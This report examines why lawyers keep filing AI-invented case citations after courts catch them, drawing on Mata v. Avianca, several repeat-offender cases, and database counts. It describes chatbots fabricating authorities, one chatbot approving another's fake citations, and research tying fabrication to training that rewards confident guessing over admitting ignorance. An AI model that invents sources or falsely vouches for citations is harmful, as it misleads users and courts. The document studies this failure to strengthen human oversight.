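# Why people repeat AI-caused errors after being caught and corrected

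## What does oversight assume when an error is flagged to a person?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the *overseer*, checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect and is accountable for the result. A lawyer does this when signing a brief that a chatbot drafted, and a programmer does it when approving a change that a coding tool proposed. People don't expect overseers to catch every mistake, but they tend to expect an overseer who is shown a missed mistake to catch the next one like it.

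Suppose a chatbot drafts a brief for a small law firm. A partner reads it, likes the argument and signs. Two weeks later, the opposing lawyer points out that two of the cited cases do not exist. The partner apologises and withdraws the brief. The following Monday, the chatbot drafts another brief with eleven citations for a different client.

The two missing cases were an *AI-caused error*, a mistake that an AI system produced and a person passed on or acted on. They became a *flagged error* when the opponent's letter pointed them out. If the partner signs the new draft and it contains another invented case, that is *repetition*, meaning that the same person or organisation lets through another error of the same kind after someone has pointed out the first.

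### The five links

"The partner will learn" combines at least five predictions, and the new draft gets a better check only if all of them come true.

1. The partner accepts that there was an error. A lawyer who thinks the missing cases are merely hard to find has nothing to fix yet.
2. The partner identifies its true cause. "I was in a hurry" and "the chatbot invents cases" suggest different remedies, and only the latter points to looking up every case.
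3. The partner changes the checking procedure that failed. A resolution to be more careful leaves the procedure as it was. Asking the same chatbot whether its cases are real adds a step, but it is not an *independent check*, meaning one whose failures do not come from whatever caused the original error.
4. The partner applies the change to new kinds of output. Someone who now confirms that each case exists may still not confirm that it supports the argument. That gap matters in practice: Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI inventions, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.
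5. The partner keeps applying the change as uneventful outputs accumulate. By the fortieth clean draft the checking has cost many hours and found nothing.

If each link held four times out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. The links are surely not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how learning can fail even when every step looks likely to hold. A partner could instead stop using the chatbot altogether, which requires little beyond the first link but gives up whatever the chatbot was good for.

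Several kinds of oversight depend on people changing their behaviour after an error is flagged. Professional sign-off makes a lawyer, doctor or engineer answerable for AI-assisted work, on the theory that this will lead them to correct their habits. In incident review, an organisation tells the people involved what went wrong and expects them to act differently next time. Companies that deploy AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often have a person approve risky actions, and that person will sometimes approve a bad one and be told about it. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, so a rater who keeps rewarding a convincing mistake helps train the model to make it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists such ratings among the sources of false output, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

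### Why courts are a good place to look

Most workplaces keep poor records of AI-caused errors. A manager who approves two bad AI-written reports a month apart may leave no record of either. Court filings, by contrast, carry a date and a signature, and an opposing lawyer has good reason to look for mistakes in them. When a judge suspects an error, the people responsible have to explain themselves, sometimes under oath, and the judge writes down what they said and did.

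*Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains what a signature means in United States federal courts under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one attorney must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, or the party must sign personally if there is no attorney. Whoever presents the paper certifies, among other things, that to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. This duty to check predates chatbots and has no exception for them. It also covers "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who stands by a filing after learning that it is wrong can commit a new violation.

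Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and fakes that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them, so the people who learned fastest may be especially hard to find.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what followed almost day by day.

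Steven Schwartz, a litigator with about thirty years' experience, had to answer Avianca's motion. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". When he typed requests such as "show me more cases", ChatGPT generated them. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the authorities it cited, and he filed it on 1 March 2023.

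Avianca's lawyers flagged the error two weeks later. They wrote that they could not locate most of the cited cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished." Neither man withdrew anything. On 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit, drafted by Schwartz, that attached what purported to be eight of them. ChatGPT had written several of these, and one cited half a dozen further cases that do not exist as cited. Schwartz did not admit that the cases were bogus until 25 May.

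*Mata* already contains a repetition by the definition above, though people usually remember it for the first filing. The lawyers submitted new invented text after both the opponent and the judge had questioned the earlier text. Castel gave this great weight, and said the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

By Schwartz's own account, the first link broke, because he could not imagine that ChatGPT made up cases and so did not believe there was an error. Castel rejected that account and concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood that the court could not find the cases either, and had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it. The two explanations call for different remedies. Better information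 about chatbots would help a lawyer who does not know that they invent cases, but it would do much less for one who is avoiding confirmation of an error he already suspects.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. The firm had already arranged training on AI. Castel accepted that the lawyers' remorse was sincere and saw "a low likelihood" that they would do it again.

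### Four ways of checking badly

Psychologists were studying how people supervise automated systems long before chatbots, and their vocabulary fits this material well.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. After twenty good answers in a row from a legal research tool, a lawyer might start verifying only one in fifty. That would be sensible with a pocket calculator, but legal research tools are much less reliable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites 2025 results from Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, or at least one in six.

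*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than other evidence, including one's own judgment. For example, an associate might clearly remember that the legislature repealed a statute, but delete a remark saying so because a chatbot describes the statute as current law.

Relying on an automated system can lead to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following automated advice that is wrong. Schwartz made one when he relied on *Varghese* after his own search failed to find it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) planted false citations in excerpts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them. A checker using GPT-5 and search tools caught 52.8% of the wrong page references. A lawyer who examined only what that checker flagged would miss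 nearly half of them without having followed any bad advice.

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation, as they do in most law offices.

### How a chatbot comes to invent a case

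A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a case, quotation or source that does not exist. Language models produce them without any defect in their training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce the statistical distribution of a vast body of text. A model of this kind gives every possible statement a probability, so it doubles as a crude classifier: count statements above some threshold as valid and the rest as errors. The paper proves that

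rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (correction terms),

where the corrections are small if wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where the data hold no pattern that separates true from false, the classifier must do badly, and so the model must generate falsehoods. Birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

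This account explains invented citations less well than invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala, who derived the once-only result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), noted that it gives no reason to expect models to make things up about facts that recur in the training text, such as references to books and articles. The result may still apply to obscure cases. For other citations, the more likely cause is what developers do after pretraining. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, and developers who tune models to such tests get models that guess. Demir tested this directly with multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of them, the options included "none of these" but not the right answer.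 Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time.

Naboulsi compared open models before and after this later training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the later-stage models but had no consistent effect in the early ones. These results are suggestive, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and a model that simply follows the instruction to cite something would behave the same way.

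Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that makes it decline to answer by default. A signal for familiar names switches that circuit off. If the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about it, the signal can still fire, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. The researchers traced this with people's names, so its role in invented legal citations is a guess.

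Newer models still fabricate citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting prompts. The share of fake citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models more harshly than ordinary use does, by asking for complete references without allowing web search. In that test, 35.3% of the responses from models released in 2026 were fabrications. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) conjectures that recent models fabricate citations because they have learned to cite what a search tool returns, and keep citing when they have no tool.

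Lower rates of fake citations are welcome, but they make the fifth link harder to keep because errors come further apart. If fake citations were scattered at random, about half of ten-citation drafts would contain none at GPT-5.1's rate, and nearly nine in ten would contain none at the lowest rate Liu and colleagues measured.

Fake citations look genuine because the form of a citation follows patterns, though its content mostly doesn't. A model learns from thousands of examples what a case name, a volume number and a federal appeals court look like together, but nothing about page 1339 of a given volume predicts which case is printed there. The fake *Varghese* opinion had a docket number that belonged to another case and named three real appellate judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Fake scholarly references also contain real details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews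 early work by Walters and Wilder, who often found real authors' names attached to fictitious titles. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. An overseer learns very little from reading such a reference closely, so someone has to look it up.

### One's own errors and other people's

After *Mata* made headlines, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals". He later called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), when Charlotin's database held 116 cases, 20 of them from that month. By May 2026 it held 1,455.

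Those totals are mostly evidence about whether people learn from others' errors, and only rough evidence, because chatbot use was also growing and many of the filers were members of the public without a lawyer. They are little help in judging whether people repeat their own errors. A lawyer who reads about *Mata* can decide that Schwartz was careless and that the case has no bearing on a careful practitioner. That is harder to decide when the lawyer's own name is on the filing. Rule 11 penalties are meant to "deter repetition of the conduct or comparable conduct by others similarly situated", and a penalty could deter the punished lawyer but not others, or the reverse. Castel's forecast was about Schwartz and LoDuca themselves. Testing such a forecast requires following the same lawyers from one filing to the next, and some lawyers did file invented cases again after courts had caught them.

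## What did lawyers do after courts caught their AI errors?

Most of the lawyers apologised, promised new procedures, put their briefs through another program or swore that they had filed the wrong draft. But they mostly failed to open each cited case and check whether it existed and what the court had decided.

The histories below come mainly from judges' written orders. These lawyers are in the record because they failed more than once, so their histories can show how lawyers repeat errors but not how common repetition is.

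### Steven Feldman and the three AI reviews

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies and people the toy maker Flycatcher sued in New York over its trademarks. On 20 June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against Affable. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla described what happened to that brief and to the two bad filings that followed it.

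Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, was the first to flag the errors. On 22 June he emailed Feldman a list of them. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull gave him until the next afternoon to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he regretted the mistakes and would replace the citations. He said he had collected many of the cases while he subscribed to a research service that later became too expensive, and that the tools he now used "did not flag the inaccuracies". He then asked MacMull to send the list of errors, although MacMull's email already included it, and to run a new draft through a citation check. MacMull declined. On 24 June Feldman wrote that he had already told the court about the problem. This was false, and MacMull informed the court himself two days later.

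Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His answer, on 11 July, invoked the scribes of ancient Assyria and promised "database reconciliation procedures". Failla remarked that most lawyers simply call this legal research. To defend himself against the charge of false citation, Feldman also contrasted himself with Schwartz and LoDuca, the lawyers in *Mata*, who had stood by their fake cases. In the same passage he made a new false citation, attributing to the *Mata* decision a sentence about them that Failla found instead in a 2023 article on a law firm's website.

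A week later Failla refused to let Feldman replace the first brief, and told him that he must know how to confirm that a case exists without the help of AI. On 8 August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief on his own initiative. It cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, with a volume and page for both an appeal and the lower court's ruling, but one reference leads to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about the definition of a pet shop. Feldman had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. He called the mistake a clerical error that occurred while he was double-checking the citations.

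At the hearing on 22 August, Failla put Feldman under oath and asked how he had checked the June brief. He said that he had located cases through online searches and then used three rounds of automated review:

1. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features.
2. He put the brief through Paxton AI, which he used as a citation checker.
3. He ran the brief through AI once more.

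He could have used Westlaw and Lexis, the two standard legal databases, at a bar association library, but he "didn't have the time" to go. When Failla suggested that he had not fully checked the citations himself before filing, he answered, "Correct, I did not."

By Feldman's own count, fourteen of the sixty cases he had cited did not exist. He suspected that the automated reviews had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that he had generated the citations with AI and never verified them. In both accounts, no one read the cases. Only Feldman's word supports the three rounds of automated review, but if they happened, they either missed the false citations, as Failla's account implies, or added them, as Feldman suspected.

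Feldman described a better procedure for the August brief. He said he had listed every case in a spreadsheet and downloaded each one from the federal courts' records system, except for *Himmelstein*, which he "already had". Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had produced the *Himmelstein* citation too. Feldman's later filings did contain fewer false references than the first. He may have been taking more care, but he had also removed most of the citations from his July answer, so fewer could be false.

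On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, because of Feldman's conduct. She wrote that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". She also found that he had acted in bad faith, because he either knew that his methods would probably produce false citations or avoided finding out. An inability to learn is a different explanation from bad faith, and most of her reasoning supports bad faith. Feldman knew where he could check a citation, and both MacMull and the judge had told him that he needed to, but he still did not do it.

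Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported in October 2026 that a New York federal judge had ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use. The judge had already ended the case over the lawyer's false citations, and noted that he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The lawyer is almost certainly Feldman, since Failla had ended his client's case in the same way and invited MacMull to apply for fees.

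### Raja Rajan and the second chatbot

Raja Rajan has been a lawyer for nearly forty years but works mostly on business matters. He had not litigated for years when he began defending his brother in a dispute with an investor in federal court in Philadelphia. About a year before the events described here, Judge Kai Scott fined him $2,500 for two motions he had written with AI that cited made-up cases, and ordered him to take classes.

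By early 2026, Rajan knew that chatbots invent cases, which Schwartz claimed not to have known in *Mata*. On 20 February he needed to file a motion in a hurry, so he had one chatbot write it and asked another whether the citations were accurate. The second chatbot approved them, and he filed. *A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that he could not remember whether Claude, ChatGPT or Grok had written the motion. The opposing lawyers found six false citations. Rajan said he knew there was a problem when he then tried to look the cases up and found that five of the citations contained errors and the sixth case did not exist.

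He used a chatbot to check the cases, although he could have looked them up himself. When he did look them up, the check worked right away.

It isn't clear how the second chatbot went wrong. A chatbot that cannot search a database of cases can only judge whether a citation looks right, and invented ones usually do. But Rajan described his checker as "an AI-assisted legal research tool" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's*, 2026), and such a tool might have searched real records. Even searching real records would not have made it reliable, as Liu and colleagues found with their GPT-5 checker.

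Rajan's motion is also a biased sample of the second chatbot's work. The filed version contains only the errors that the chatbot missed, and the chatbot may have caught others. Lawyers whose second chatbot caught every error never have to explain themselves to a judge. His case shows that one AI can approve another's fabrications, but not how often that happens.

Scott's standing order requires lawyers who use generative AI in citing legal authority to disclose it and certify that every citation has been verified as accurate. Rajan argued that the order did not clearly require "human verification only". He also said that he was short of time, that the other side had refused to discuss the underlying dispute with him, and that he did not normally do this kind of work. Scott (2026), in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*, rejected all of these defenses. She wrote that Rajan could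 have asked for more time, and that any first-year law student knows to make sure that a case supports the point for which it is cited.

Rajan proposed a penalty of $950, since he had already paid more than $73,000 in other sanctions. At the hearing he asked for whatever was reasonable "to stop me from this nonsense". On 20 April 2026 Scott fined him $5,000, ordered him to take more classes and told him to prove that he had taken the earlier ones. She saw an "inability or unwillingness to rectify his behavior" and did not say which.

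### The "wrong draft" in Coomer v. Lindell

Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster defended Mike Lindell and his company MyPillow against a defamation suit by Eric Coomer, an executive at the voting-machine company Dominion. Their brief of 25 February 2025 contained nearly thirty defective citations, including cases that did not exist, incorrect quotations, and rulings credited to the wrong court. Judge Nina Wang raised the errors herself at a pretrial hearing. Kachouroff told her that he had drafted the brief and "then we ran it through AI", and that he had not checked the citations afterwards but had left that to DeMaster.

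A few days after Wang ordered them to explain, the two lawyers gave a different account in writing, saying they had checked everything but filed the wrong draft by mistake. Wang (2025), in *Coomer v. Lindell*, compared this account with their file names, timestamps and emails. On the evening before filing, DeMaster had emailed Kachouroff a version both described as final, with a report on its citations from Westlaw, a legal database. That version was substantially the brief they filed, and it still cited three cases that do not exist, so having the report did not by itself keep false citations out.

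The draft that they now called correct also contained errors. Its heading named the court as the "District of Cite District", and it repeated some errors that Wang had mentioned at the hearing and two that she had not. The accompanying notes dated the work to 24 and 25 April, after she had demanded an explanation. If those dates are right, the lawyers removed the invented cases without properly checking the remaining citations.

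A week after Wang's demand, the same lawyers filed corrections in a Wisconsin case, *Pelishek v. City of Sheboygan*, where they had also cited cases that do not exist. Wang took this as evidence that the Colorado brief was not an isolated mistake. The corrections may also be a sign of learning, since someone had apparently checked old work for the same fault. On 7 July 2025, Wang fined DeMaster $3,000, and Kachouroff and his firm another $3,000 jointly. She called this the least severe sanction enough to deter them.

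After the trial, a brief for Lindell's company Frankspeech relied on a ruling called *Capital Solutions*. The brief attributed it to the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court whose published decisions bind federal judges in Colorado. The ruling is real, but it came from a trial court in Kansas and concerned a different clause of the Seventh Amendment. In a March 2026 response reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*, Wang wrote that she had already punished the lawyers for "this exact type of error" and that her earlier sanctions seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact". She did not find that AI had caused the new mistake, but she wrote that lawyers must check their citations whether or not they used it.

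Kachouroff admitted a "real error" but denied that a chatbot was to blame. He said he had checked the brief's citations and used no generative AI except Westlaw's, for research. Wang issued her final decision on 7 May 2026, and Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* quotes it at length. She doubted that human error alone explained the mistake. The brief named the wrong court twice in one sentence, and the 2025 brief contained the same kind of mistake about two other real cases. But she based the new $5,000 fine on Kachouroff's failure to review the brief reasonably, so she did not have to decide what caused the error. She did not refer him to the Virginia bar, because he said he was giving up trial work for health reasons.

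*Coomer* therefore certainly shows lawyers repeatedly failing to check their work, but only probably shows them repeating an AI-caused error. Wang's remark about remedial impact may also have been a little harsh. The lawyers went from nearly thirty defective citations in one brief to one that she singled out in the other. If that was the only one, their checking had improved a good deal but was still inadequate.

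### More invented cases after the warning

Fisher (2026), writing for a panel of five judges in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, described how AI errors multiplied in a New York foreclosure appeal after the other side flagged them. Joshua Douglass represented Jean LeTennier, who had spent years trying to undo a judgment in favour of Deutsche Bank.

Douglass's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. The bank's lawyers pointed this out and asked for sanctions. Douglass answered that these were citation or formatting errors and that he would correct them in his next brief. His papers opposing the sanctions cited more invented cases. In the next brief, he conceded that citing fictitious cases is "a serious error" but corrected none of them. He then sent the court two letters that cited more fabricated cases. When the judges reviewed his earlier papers, they found others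 in a motion they had already granted. They counted at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings, more than half of which came after the bank's warning.

One invented case, *Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan*, supposedly "clarified" the rule at the centre of the appeal. Douglass also cited a real foreclosure decision for the opposite of what the judges held.

At oral argument in October 2025, he reluctantly admitted that he had used AI. He said he had checked his papers and estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. He also argued that the fake cases were not "germane" to the appeal. Someone who finds a few fake cases acceptable has little reason to check further.

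Douglass was the lawyer answerable for the errors, but LeTennier may have produced them by drafting with a chatbot while Douglass signed. The files' metadata indicated that many of the documents came from a program in LeTennier's name, and Douglass seemed unfamiliar with some of the papers he had supposedly written. LeTennier had also filed a long series of motions by himself in the lower court. In January 2026 the court fined Douglass $5,000 for the fabricated citations and $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. LeTennier also had to pay $2,500.

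### Gordon Rees and repetition by a firm

An organisation can repeat an error even if each person in it makes that error only once. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, one of the hundred largest American law firms by revenue, seems to have done this, but much of the evidence consists of accusations.

In 2025, the lawyer Cassie Preston represented a creditor of a bankrupt Alabama hospital. Her firm had an AI policy, in place since June 2023, that required staff to verify AI-prepared material before using it outside the firm. Judge Christopher Hawkins described what happened in the case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025).

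At hearings on 8 and 15 July, Hawkins told Preston that the rules she cited did not support her argument. Preston insisted that one of her cases was specifically about Medicare, the public health insurance programme, but it was about a natural gas company. On 29 July she filed a motion asking him to reconsider that contained invented cases and quotations. The hospital and its lender each sent the court a list of the errors and suggested that AI was responsible. On 26 August, less than ninety minutes before the hearing, Preston filed two more documents with bad citations, in which she reused one of the fabricated quotations and attributed it to a different case.

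Hawkins asked her whether anyone had used generative AI in preparing the motion. "No, sir," she said. She told him that a younger lawyer had started the motion and that she had not checked the citations as well as she should have. In October she admitted that this was misleading. She said she had not used AI on the motion herself but had known that someone else had, and that person was not one of the firm's junior lawyers.

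Gordon Rees responded much more thoroughly than Preston had. It paid $55,721 for the other parties' legal fees. It pulled about 2,700 documents she had prepared, and a partner checked the citations in the court filings among them. He found a Georgia case in which someone had already told the court about another of her AI fabrications. The firm gave her co-counsel on every case she had been handling alone, adopted a mandatory citation-checking policy on 19 September, and used her case as a warning at its partners' retreat. It had no specific record of her acknowledging either version of its AI policy.

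On 20 November 2025 Hawkins reprimanded Preston, who had already left the firm, and revoked her permission to appear in his court. He imposed no further sanction on Gordon Rees, provided that it took additional steps on training. According to the ABA Journal, the firm had to give all its lawyers his opinion and its updated policies and confirm that they had received them.

Two more episodes involve another Gordon Rees lawyer. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a 3 December 2025 order in *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol*. Federal magistrate judge Carolyn Delaney found that several of the firm's citations did not support the descriptions attached to them, and warned its lawyers not to file AI-hallucinated citations. The order came after the new checking policy, but the lawyers may have written the brief before the policy.

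The last episode is only an accusation. In early 2026, opposing lawyers in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* complained that a Gordon Rees brief reversed the holdings of real cases and quoted words that do not appear in them. They said the partner responsible was the same one as in *Villalovos-Gutierrez*. They did not say outright that AI caused the errors, and Above the Law points out that lawyers were misstating cases long before ChatGPT.

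It is well established that Preston repeated the errors, and she admitted that someone had used AI. If the *Huynh* accusations are right, a second Gordon Rees lawyer got citations wrong again soon after a judge's warning, despite a firm policy written to prevent such errors. That would still not show that a chatbot was involved.

### The lawyers' own explanations

Lawyers facing a fine have good reason to choose the explanation most likely to reduce it, so their accounts are self-serving. Judges could test several of these accounts, which tended not to hold up. Kachouroff and DeMaster's claim that they had filed the wrong draft was inconsistent with their own emails. Preston withdrew her denial. Feldman blamed the cost of legal databases, but he knew of a library where he could use them.

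Admissions that made a lawyer look worse deserve more weight. Feldman admitted under oath that he had not fully checked the brief. Rajan told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he "definitely, definitely took a shortcut". Both men used a quick check although they knew of a slower one that would have worked.

Lack of time is a recurring explanation. Feldman had no time for the library, and Rajan thought his deadline was about to expire. Preston said she had too little time to learn an area of law new to her, and Hawkins accepted that events in her personal life had made it hard to keep up with her work. These explanations are believable, though they do not excuse the filings. Hurry is a common reason both for asking a chatbot to write a brief and for skipping the check, so a busy lawyer's own review is not an independent safeguard against repeating the error.

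Several of these lawyers had also divided the work. LoDuca signed what Schwartz had researched, Kachouroff left the citations to DeMaster, and Preston signed a motion that someone else had prepared with AI. When a judge corrects the lawyer who signed, whoever did the work may not change how they do it.

### Which link broke?

Some of this conduct was deceit rather than a failure to learn. When Preston said "No, sir", she knew that someone had used AI, so teaching her how chatbots invent cases would not have made her answer more honest. Deceit doesn't explain the bad citations she filed the same morning, which may simply have gone unchecked. Hiding the cause of an error can obstruct learning, though, because people can't easily ask colleagues for help with a problem they are denying. Her firm began its review only after Hawkins had ordered it to explain itself.

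Feldman's conduct, as Failla described it, was closer to refusal. He had a workable way to check and did not use it despite repeated warnings. Rajan is the best example of a real failure to learn. He doesn't seem to have hidden his use of AI, he had been to court over the same problem before, and he added a check, but it was the wrong one.

For each case, the table below gives the earliest of the five links that seems to have broken. These assignments are rough because they depend partly on what the lawyers chose to say.

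| Lawyer | Time from the warning to the next bad filing | Earliest broken link | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass | None: the answer to the warning contained more fakes | Accepting the error | Called invented cases formatting errors |
| Preston | Less than a month | Accepting the error | Kept defending the same argument and reused a fabricated quotation |
| Feldman | 19 days | Identifying the cause | Blamed his lack of database access |
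| Kachouroff and DeMaster | More than two months | Identifying the cause | Blamed a mix-up between drafts |
| Rajan | About a year | Changing the procedure | Asked a second chatbot to verify the first |

If a lawyer's only problem was filing the wrong draft or losing a database subscription, better file names or a cheaper database would fix it without the lawyer having to read the cases.

None of these lawyers clearly failed at the fourth link, applying a new check to new kinds of output. Kachouroff came closest, because his later error involved a real case rather than an invented one, but Wang had already caught him attributing real cases to the wrong court. None clearly failed at the fifth link either, keeping up the check as clean drafts accumulate. Rajan may have been careful for some months and then stopped, but the record doesn't establish this.

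Most of the others repeated the error too quickly for good habits to have worn off. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama describes an even faster example, *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, in which a lawyer filed more than fifteen documents with invented material across eight related cases in about three months. He filed many of them after being warned, and one was his response to an order asking him to explain the fabricated citations.

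But court records probably exaggerate how quickly people repeat their errors. Once a judge has caught an invented case, everyone involved reads that lawyer's next citations closely, so they are very likely to catch a second error in the same lawsuit. A lawyer who checks carefully for two years, relaxes, and then cites another invented case before a different judge could easily be mistaken for a first offender.

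## How common is repetition, and do sanctions deter it?

No one has measured how often lawyers repeat AI-caused errors after a court catches them. There are decent counts of the errors judges have written about, and one rough count of lawyers who appear more than once. Judges have still had to decide what penalty will stop a lawyer from repeating the error, and some have drawn firm conclusions about deterrence from numbers that can't support those conclusions.

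### What the database counts

Most published totals come from Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, which lists warnings as well as fines. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, a choice Charlotin describes as a judgment call.

The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

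Most of the people in the collection are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). Lee (2026) attributed 64% of the entries in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, but warned that these shares are not error rates. Lawyers are the better group for studying repetition because they keep filing briefs for years, whereas most members of the public have one lawsuit.

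The American entries involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. In mid-October, Vaquill counted 361 so far for 2026.

Within 2026, though, the worldwide count for all filers has been falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Part of that fall may disappear, because decisions take a long time to reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting Robert's 2026 figures from the latest total leaves about 940 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added roughly a third more old cases after 2025 ended. A smaller increase, 23%, would bring the third quarter of 2026 up to the first quarter's present figure.

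### The missing denominator

A rising count would show that sanctions fail only if nothing else that feeds the count had changed. Roughly,

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts containing a fake × share of those drafts filed uncorrected × share of bad filings that lead to a recorded decision.

Sanctions are supposed to work mainly on the third term, by making people check. The hypothetical figures below show how the count can triple while checking improves.

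| Hypothetical | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Drafts containing a fabricated citation | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those drafts filed uncorrected | 20% | 10% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of those that lead to a recorded decision | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 300 |

In this example, the share of fakes that filers let through falls by half, and the error rate per AI-assisted filing falls from 1% to 0.5%. Someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that the problem was getting much worse.

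AI use in legal work has grown, and so has self-representation. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. The level is uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, but the researchers calibrated their estimate against filings with known AI fabrications. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

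People are also looking harder for AI errors. A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* describes a growing network of lawyers who track down their peers' mistakes, using alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases". Charlotin found three or four examples a month at first, and later often received that many in a day.

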